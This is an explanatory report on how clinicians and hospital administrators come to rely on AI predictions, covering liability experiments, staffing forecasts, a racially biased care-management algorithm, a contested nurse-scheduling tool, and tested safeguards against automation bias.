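Clinicians may also follow advice they doubt because they fear being sued. In interviews for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians worried about being sued for not acting on a model's warning, or for acting too slowly. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared legal trouble if their assessment of a patient differed from an AI's.

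*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations in which British diabetes and obstetrics clinicians used an AI tool with actors as patients. The clinicians expected to be liable for any harm whether they accepted the AI's advice or rejected it. But a clinician who rejected it would also have to explain why, an obvious question for a lawyer to ask in court. Advice was therefore most likely to sway a clinician when it seemed second-best but defensible, since anyone would reject an absurd recommendation.

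Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, explain why clinicians tend to bear the blame under the law of England and Wales. A patient who sues the software's developer must identify a defect and prove that it caused the harm, which is expensive when nobody can easily see how the AI reached its answer. The consumer protection law dates from 1987 and does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware. Suing the clinician for negligence is easier. The hospital usually pays, but only if the patient proves that the clinician was at fault. Clinicians could try to recover some money from the developer, but they would face the same problems of proof, and a contract might rule it out. Lawton, a doctor who also leads a hospital trust's work on clinical AI, lists "potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

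### How jurors and the public assign blame

Experiments suggest that clinicians are right to think that disagreeing with an AI can count against them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

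The table groups the ratings by the dose the physician actually gave.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

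(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

In the first two columns, the physician gave the same ordinary treatment and the patient came to the same harm. American participants in 2020 still rated the physician 1.22 points lower if an AI had recommended something else. In 2023 this penalty was 0.42 points. The pattern replicated, as Tacconelli and colleagues report, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways, since both studies excluded many participants who failed attention or comprehension checks. Among German physicians, the penalty for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice was not statistically significant.

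Nearly all the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so participants mostly thought the physician's decision was reasonable. Unlike a jury, they didn't hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with each other.

The penalty looks larger when the AI was clearly right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and almost three-quarters when the AI had found it.

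Participants were more lenient when told about the AI's errors. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people assume AI is nearly perfect unless told otherwise.

How the radiologist used the AI also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment by the same group, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided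 against a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, although the two groups of participants may not be comparable.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that the cost of disagreeing with AI pushes radiologists to agree, and that patients then pay through unnecessary scans and worry. How strong that push is depends on more than jurors' attitudes. Tobia and colleagues separate the risk into two parts:

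legal risk = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

Suppose a doctor thinks that following an AI's advice has a 6% chance of harming the patient and that rejecting it has a 5% chance. If a jury would find against the doctor in 50% of cases where following the advice caused harm, and in 75% of cases where rejecting it did, the legal risk is 3% for following and 3.75% for rejecting. Following the advice is then legally safer for the doctor but worse for the patient. If following it had a 10% chance of causing harm, the legal risk would be 5%, and rejecting it would be better for both of them. With these invented figures, legal risk favors the worse choice only when the two chances of harm are close. Hart was sure that the fluids were dangerous, so fear of a lawsuit would have given him little reason to obey, though a nurse who refuses an order may also fear discipline.

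Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* that people held a hospital more responsible for harm when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. In those cases, people also said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works, people reacted less negatively when the doctor had combined the AI's output with an independent assessment.

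This gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician visibly involved. That may protect patients if the clinician has the time and authority to disagree with the AI. If the clinician merely approves the AI's output, the hospital may look better while the clinician takes on more of the blame.

### What courts have decided

Courts have so far given clinicians little guidance on AI. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so researchers rely on invented ones. Most malpractice claims settle privately, out of court, and those that reach trial can take years.

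For now, the general rules of negligence apply. American juries usually hear experts from both sides and decide whether the physician acted reasonably. English courts use the test from a 1957 case, *Bolam*, which is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Neither rule settles whether a reasonable clinician should follow an AI that is usually right but seems wrong about a particular patient. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, found that the duties of clinicians, hospitals and software companies also remained poorly defined.

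Jurors' attitudes can matter even when a case never reaches them. Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate settlements according to what they expect a jury to decide. If lawyers expect jurors to punish a doctor for overruling an AI, the hospital may pay more to settle, and its managers may then discourage staff from overruling the AI.

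## How do hospital administrators come to rely on AI forecasts?

Administrators choose the software that produces the alerts and set the protocols that staff follow. They also act on predictions themselves when they schedule nurses, plan for the beds that will be free once today's patients go home, and choose which patients to offer extra care. Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, gives its nurse managers software that shows which beds are free and how many nurses are on each unit.

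Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids, could see that his patient had a dialysis catheter, but a manager planning next month's shifts can't check a forecast this way because the patients haven't arrived yet. Managers mostly see totals and averages, and may learn of a mistake weeks later from an overtime bill or a complaint.

Administrators also have the records to check how well a model's predictions match outcomes across a whole population, if they ask someone to make the comparison. Clinicians can't judge this because, as Sánchez points out, they see alerts one patient at a time.

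### What a forecast of 20 patients leaves out

Suppose an AI model predicts that a ward will have 20 patients next Tuesday. The ward needs one nurse for every five patients, so the manager schedules four nurses. The prediction is the average for 20 comparable days, on which the number of patients ranged from 15 to 27.

| Patients | Days | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 to 20 | 11 | 4 |
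| 21 to 25 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 | 1 | 6 |

Four nurses would have been too few on 8 of the 20 days. On the busiest day, each would have had almost seven patients. A ward for planned operations might also average 20 patients but never have more than 22, so its four nurses would have at most 5.5 patients each. The manager sees the same forecast for both wards, although the first is much more likely to run dangerously short of nurses.

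A fifth nurse would be needed on 40% of days and spare on the other 60%. Scheduling one is worthwhile if:

0.4 × harm of being one nurse short > 0.6 × cost of one spare nurse

Scheduling a fifth nurse is worthwhile whenever being a nurse short is more than 1.5 times as bad as paying for a spare one. A sixth nurse would be needed on only one day in 20, so being short would have to be more than 19 times as bad. Many managers would probably want the fifth nurse and not the sixth, but they can't work this out from a forecast of 20 alone. They also need to know how often demand exceeds the forecast.

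Monthly totals can hide the problem too. Over the 20 days, the daily patient counts add up to 400, exactly as forecast, and the ward uses 80 nursing shifts, or five patients per nurse. A manager who checks only these totals will think the forecast and the staffing were perfect, even though having enough nurses every day would have taken 88 shifts.

The staffing decision can make a low forecast look right. If the ward sends any patients beyond 20 elsewhere, its records will show 20 patients on each of the eight busiest days. The recorded average falls to 18.8, and a model that learns from these records will forecast too few patients next time.

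Administrators can also misread accurate discharge forecasts by treating probable discharges as certain. Suppose the software lists ten patients who each have a 60% chance of going home tomorrow. A bed manager who counts on ten free beds will usually be short, because on average only six of the patients will leave. If their departures are independent, all ten will go home on fewer than 1% of such days.

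### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

Administrators could rely on misleading predictions from any model. The best-documented case involved care-management programmes, which many American health systems run to give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems used commercial algorithms to choose whom to offer them to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

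The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital treated this as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

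The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, possibly because Black patients found it harder to get care or had less reason to trust doctors. A more accurate prediction of cost would still have included this difference.

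To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working model probably couldn't match that, because it would have to predict patients' health, while the simulation used their actual health. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

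Predicting cost was a defensible choice, because the programmes aimed partly to save money. The patients ranked as highest risk by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the health model. The whole industry also judged these products by how well they predicted cost. A careful administrator who compared ten of them on accuracy would still have missed the problem, because the comparison used the wrong outcome.

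UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm, welcomed the finding that it was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company added that the score was only one of several factors meant to guide the selection of patients, and that the most important was the doctor's own knowledge. Obermeyer and colleagues had checked how much difference the doctors made by comparing actual enrolment with simulated alternatives.

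| How patients were chosen | Share who were Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment was very close to a random choice among patients with similar scores. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, though the simulations leave out administrative obstacles that also affected who enrolled. An administrator who relied on doctors to catch the algorithm's mistakes would have had little protection against them.

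Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, objected that the study covered only one centre and said hospitals should combine such scores with other information. She also described the algorithm as a rules-based system, not AI. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias in the scores. This partly answers the objection about the single centre, though it didn't show how other hospitals used the scores.

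The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. By one measure, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients with the same scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth in a letter to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

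Changing what the model predicts also helped in a November 2026 reanalysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, which fitted new models to the variables from the original study. Predicting health instead of cost reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions per patient, when the average patient had 1.35. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check for racial bias alone would have missed. The health model did not show this gap.

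### Relying on the seller's evidence

Administrators often have to judge a tool before anyone at their hospital has used it. Scientific American notes that no single body vets AI tools the way one vets new drugs, so hospitals often have to validate the tools themselves. Much of the available evidence comes from the seller, as it did when hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model.

A seller's claims about a forecasting product may be true and still leave out what a hospital manager needs to know. The software company symplr advertises that its staffing product can forecast demand up to 60 days ahead and help managers reduce overtime. A manager would also need to know how far off the forecasts usually are, and whether they are more accurate than last year's numbers for the same week.

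Hospitals can expect AI tools that write up doctors' notes to save more time than they do. In pilots, these tools cut documentation time by 31% to 47%, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026). Scientific American reports that studies have found savings of almost nothing to 22 minutes a day. Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care told the magazine that everyone had rushed in expecting to save hours, and asked what return a hospital gets from saving six minutes.

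Even time savings reported in hours need checking. The director of a heart-procedure unit at Mount Sinai in New York said an AI agent that phones patients before their procedures had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, which is about 40 hours a month, or a quarter of a full-time job. A Mount Sinai nurse testified that nurses still have to check the agent's work. If the 200 hours leave out that time, the real saving is smaller.

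The Digital Medicine Society estimates that roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never lead to sustained use, which suggests that managers don't simply believe what sellers tell them. But it attributes the failures mainly to disrupted routines, poor data systems and clinicians' distrust, so hospitals may be dropping some accurate tools too. Adopting AI can also benefit patients. Across 26 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, AI that helped read stroke scans doubled the rate of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot, and patients were in better condition when they left hospital.

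### How many hospitals test their models?

Local validation gives administrators evidence that doesn't depend on the seller. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. According to a University of Minnesota summary, 61% of the hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

Federal figures from the same survey are much higher, with 80% of hospitals testing for accuracy in 2023 and 73% for bias. The difference seems to arise because the federal totals include hospitals that tested only a few of their models, while the lower figures nearly match the share that tested all or most of them.

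| Hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |

Testing became more thorough in 2024, although the share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed. Few hospitals said they did none, but 15% answered "don't know" about testing for accuracy and 21% about testing for bias. In those hospitals, the person who answered the survey may be assuming that someone else has checked.

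Hospitals often make several groups responsible for testing AI. In 2024, 66% of hospitals gave this responsibility to an AI committee or task force, 60% to department heads, 55% to a senior executive and 41% to IT staff. About three-quarters named more than one group. Different groups may notice different problems, but each may also leave the checking to the others.

Hospitals that built their own predictive models were more likely to test them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. So were hospitals with higher profit margins and those in a larger health system. This is worrying because 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their electronic records supplier in 2024, and the hospitals that depend most on a seller's evidence seem less likely to test the models themselves.

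The survey doesn't show how good the tests were. A hospital that had tested the care-management algorithm against patients' costs would have found it accurate, and almost equally so for Black and White patients. The hospital could then truthfully have reported that it had tested for both accuracy and bias.

### An AI scheduler and its critics

HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital group in the United States, uses software called Timpani to schedule nurses. HCA developed it with the data company Palantir and introduced it at nine sites in 2023. More than 130 HCA hospitals now use it.

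Timpani, a scheduling tool used by HCA Healthcare, combines forecasts of patient numbers with nurses' skills and preferences to generate a schedule, which a manager then reviews. An HCA director said in 2023 that this had cut the time spent on scheduling from 10 to 20 hours a month to one hour, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. HCA reported in *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) that nurses got 98% of the days off they requested. A director at one hospital said she had reassured staff who worried about machine errors by promising to review the schedules herself.

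A manager who has an hour to check a monthly schedule has less time for each shift in a larger unit. If 40 nurses each work 12 shifts a month, the manager has 7.5 seconds for each of the 480 shifts. The manager could still look closely at a few difficult nights if the software pointed them out. But the software saves time partly because the manager no longer thinks about each shift, and a manager who did might have noticed that two new nurses were alone on a Sunday.

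Wells and Park give a much darker account in *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry. They call AI a "marketing term" and argue that a tool should be judged by how it shifts power in the workplace as well as by whether it works. *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), an article on the study in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, reports that nurses blamed Timpani for assigning six shifts in a row, ignoring requests for days off and, in one case, leaving an intensive care shift severely understaffed.

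The main evidence came from focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, followed by a workshop with about 60. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union campaigning against Palantir. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable measure of the software's effects. Wells and Park acknowledge they can't tell how common these experiences are.

The nurses' complaints and HCA's 98% figure can both be true. HCA has about 100,000 nurses, so if each asked for one day off a month, refusing 2% of the requests would still disappoint 2,000 nurses a month. The figure also covers only requests for days off. It doesn't show whether each shift had enough staff, so an administrator who used it to judge safety would make the same mistake as one who used cost to judge illness.

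HCA and the nurses also disagree about who can change a schedule. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said nobody at his hospital could, because a team in Nashville controlled the schedules and staff could reach it only through the app. National Nurses United's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* likewise claims an "anonymous office in Nashville" has replaced local managers. HCA says nursing leaders at its hospitals can modify or override schedules when patients' needs require it. Practice may vary between hospitals, or managers may be able to change schedules but rarely do. HCA could help settle this by publishing how often local managers change the schedules.

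The dispute continued in December 2026, when HCA nurses protested in Tampa, Florida. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani found that the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse, said that it created partial shifts when the department didn't need them and left gaps at busy times. As in the ward example, but on a smaller scale, a day's nursing hours can match its total demand and still fall at the wrong times. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds faster and prevents deaths.

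Some hospitals leave the final decision with someone who can see the patients. At the infusion centres of the University of California, San Francisco, where patients receive drugs through a drip, software suggests a nurse for each patient, and the charge nurse accepts or rejects the suggestion. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* reports that the director of nursing credits the software with fairer workloads and less burnout.

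Nurses often disagree with software estimates of how much care a ward needs. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 nurses, reported by Advisory Board (2024), half said that their employers used algorithms to estimate how sick patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of these, 69% said that their assessments differed from the computer's. The survey can't show which were right. But the estimates depend on nurses entering information promptly, so the software could underestimate a ward's needs when nurses are too busy to update the records.

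### Do managers trust forecasts too much?

The surveys, company statements and nurses' accounts are only indirect evidence of administrators' reliance on forecasts. None of them shows what a manager would have decided without the forecast, so we can't use them to distinguish over-reliance from a shortage of money or staff. A manager may know that a ward needs five nurses but schedule four because the budget allows no more. The manager then uses the forecast to justify the decision, and a better forecast would not change it.

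The results of the experiments with clinicians may not apply to administrators. Administrators can't examine a patient to check a forecast, which might make them more dependent on it. But they have more time than a doctor in an emergency, and can compare last month's forecasts with what happened.

Managers may follow the forecast to protect themselves from blame, much as doctors do when they fear being sued. In the ward example, a manager who always scheduled five nurses would have at least one to spare on 12 of the 20 days and might have to explain the cost each time. One who scheduled four could point to the forecast whenever the ward ran short.

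Researchers could measure how much managers rely on forecasts with the method from the pathology experiment. Managers would choose staffing levels for real past days, see a forecast that was sometimes wrong, and choose again. Some would see only "20 patients" and others "20 patients, with more than 20 on two days in five". If the second group scheduled the fifth nurse more often, showing only a single figure would be part of the problem. To test whether budgets matter more, the researchers could tell half of each group that extra nurses cost their ward nothing.

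## What can clinicians do before acting on a prediction?

Clinicians rarely choose which AI their hospital uses or when it raises an alert, but they usually have some control over what they do before acting on its output. AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, describes clinicians as becoming the "final filter" for AI's mistakes, and warns that people don't always review its output effectively. Researchers have tested several ways to help clinicians catch these mistakes. A safeguard that makes clinicians warier of everything will also lead them to reject some good advice, so we have to count that as well as the mistakes they catch.

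### Judging the case first

Clinicians can write down their own answer before they look at the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that people think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

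| Picked the right ingredient | All photographs | Photographs the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs cut the share of wrong AI suggestions that participants followed from 64% to 48%, but participants still did much worse on the photographs the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, partly because the AI was wrong only a quarter of the time. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants with forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately.

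The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. Participants tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the design less. This could be a problem in hospitals, because staff may find ways around a step they dislike.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having professionals make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, so the right answer was fairly certain.

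| Radiologists' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's results with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first was associated with accuracy that was 4 percentage points higher when the AI was wrong and 2 points lower when it was right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time across all findings. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. Even with an accurate AI, judging first could be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

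Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first seemed to take no extra time. This may be partly because the radiologists paid little attention to the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, which Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The study used an AI that helped diagnose skin conditions. Physicians deferred to it more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, but their accuracy held steady even when it gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, so making their own judgement first may be most useful to clinicians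 early in their careers.

Clinicians can form their own judgment before seeing the AI's prediction, but this doesn't remove the AI's influence. In the radiography study by Rainey and colleagues, participants answered before seeing the AI's feedback, but wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points.

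Doctors who use a chatbot should also keep their own answer out of the prompt. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI seemed to draw on physicians' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had pasted them in, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor who wants a second opinion can write an answer on paper, give the chatbot only the facts of the case, and then compare the two.

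Writing down the first answer also helps clinicians learn their own habits. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then reviewing which changes helped and which did harm. A doctor who did this for a few months might find that most of their harmful changes involved one kind of patient.

### Prompts at points of disagreement

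Clinicians can save time by reconsidering only when they and the AI disagree. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested prompts to reconsider after disagreement in a randomised trial. Ninety-six physicians each diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, then saw advice from GPT-5.2. If they disagreed with it, they could revise their answer. The four groups of 24 differed in what the researchers told them about how clinicians and AI developers would share responsibility.

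| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 50% | 38 points |
| "Dynamic", with cues at points of disagreement | 72% | 4 points |

The dynamic version raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no statement (confidence interval about 4 to 21 points). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference, much as trying to make pilots feel accountable had failed in the flight simulator. Telling them that responsibility was equal made their confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. It may also have made their diagnoses worse, but that difference was not statistically significant.

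The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the prompts helped physicians reject bad advice. Recent LLMs answer most examination questions correctly, so physicians may have improved mainly by accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. That is still a benefit, but it may not extend to messier cases where the AI is wrong more often. When a physician and the AI agreed, the physician went straight to the next case, so the prompts could not help correct mistakes that both had made.

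Prompting clinicians on every case could make things worse. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to LLMs, notes that some studies found that forcing prompts could increase automation bias or contribute to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they see so many.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A busy doctor would benefit from knowing which of an AI's answers are most doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system on 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside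 each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light.

The ratings came from three LLMs, listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the trial as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was rating advice based on its own output. Their average confidence in the recommendation determined the colour.

| Average confidence | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests | Red |
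| Above that accuracy but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw the warnings, which can be read at a glance, scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be very small or nearly twice that. The estimate is an average over all six cases. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points in the three cases with errors.

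Physicians saw both parts of the warning or neither, so the trial can't show which part helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it varied between cases while the accuracy figure stayed the same. ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests was also a poor guide to the trial's recommendations, half of which contained errors. A trial could settle the question by showing four groups of physicians the figure, the light, both or neither.

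The light may have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. GPT-5.1 hadn't made the errors it was rating, and a model is probably worse at spotting its own mistakes. The other two models may share some of its mistakes, since companies train LLMs on similar text. In the invented example below, an LLM answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the warning system wrongly flags 90 of the 900 right answers.

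| | Planted errors | The LLM's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 47% | 31% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 2% | 7% |

The warnings are still useful in the second column, but 60 wrong answers now have no warning. A doctor who is used to checking only flagged answers will miss them, so the safeguard would itself cause omission errors. A green light from three models might also persuade doctors more than a single model's answer would. Researchers could test for this by showing a green light beside some wrong answers. If doctors who saw the light did worse on those cases than doctors who didn't, they would be trusting the light too much.

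### Stating the error rate

A simpler step is to tell people how often an AI is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tried this with 175 university students. The students classified pictures of tissue samples for an invented disease by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had slightly more light cells than dark ones.

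| What students read about the AI beforehand | Errors on the ten samples |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| No figure | 29% |

The students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read no figure, but the difference was significant only in the last five of the ten samples. Their results did not differ significantly from those of students who read the equivalent accuracy rate. The experiment gives only weak support to Vicente and Matute's advice to emphasise the error rate, but stating the error rate is as easy as stating the accuracy rate, so there is little reason not to do it.

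The figures did not seem to make students reject good advice, since all three groups did about equally well on the other samples. But the task was easy enough that students hardly needed the advice, so doctors facing a difficult scan might react differently.

Students who read no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. This was the closest of the three groups' estimates to the true rate of 17%, yet these students had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't tell people which answers to doubt. A warning that the AI often misjudged samples with slightly more light cells than dark would probably have helped more. Similarly, a warning that an AI is unreliable for dialysis patients is more useful to a doctor than its average error rate for the whole hospital.

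Vicente and Matute also tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In one online experiment, the warning cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In the next, volunteers made errors on 32% of these samples with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that was not significant. Volunteers who had no AI made errors on 4%. A general disclaimer at the bottom of a screen is therefore unlikely to be enough protection.

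### Training

Despite 20 hours of training, a popular remedy, physicians in the earlier Qazi trial were misled by ChatGPT's errors. The later trial required at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating an LLM's answers, and the warnings still improved scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so they can't show how much the training helped.

The content of the training probably matters. A lecture on AI's mistakes gives doctors much the same information as a general warning. Practicing on cases where the AI is sometimes wrong, then seeing the right answers, is closer to the feedback that helped people in other experiments adjust their trust. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with an exercise that included an AI chatbot. To find out whether such courses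 work, researchers could randomly assign doctors to take one or not, then test how both groups respond to good and bad AI advice.

Training also takes a lot of time. Twenty hours for each of 500 doctors is 10,000 hours, more than five years of one doctor's working time. Some of what they learn will go out of date, because a new model may not make the mistakes they practised on.

### Asking a colleague

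A colleague may notice something that both the first clinician and the AI missed. In the intensive care simulation, asking a senior colleague could have stopped some of the unsafe doses that physicians would otherwise have allowed, but nobody tested what the colleague would have said.

Clinicians who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's may be less likely to ask for a second opinion. Fogliato and colleagues let the veterinary radiologists mark findings on which they would want a colleague's opinion. When radiologists identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's results from the start wanted a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. The estimates are rough, partly because some radiologists never asked for an opinion. But committing to an answer before seeing the AI's results may have made radiologists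 more confident in it.

For a serious decision, it can be worth asking a colleague even when the AI agrees with the clinician. Consulting someone only after a disagreement won't reveal mistakes that the clinician and the AI share. The radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start wanted a second opinion on only 1% of the findings that both they and the AI had identified.

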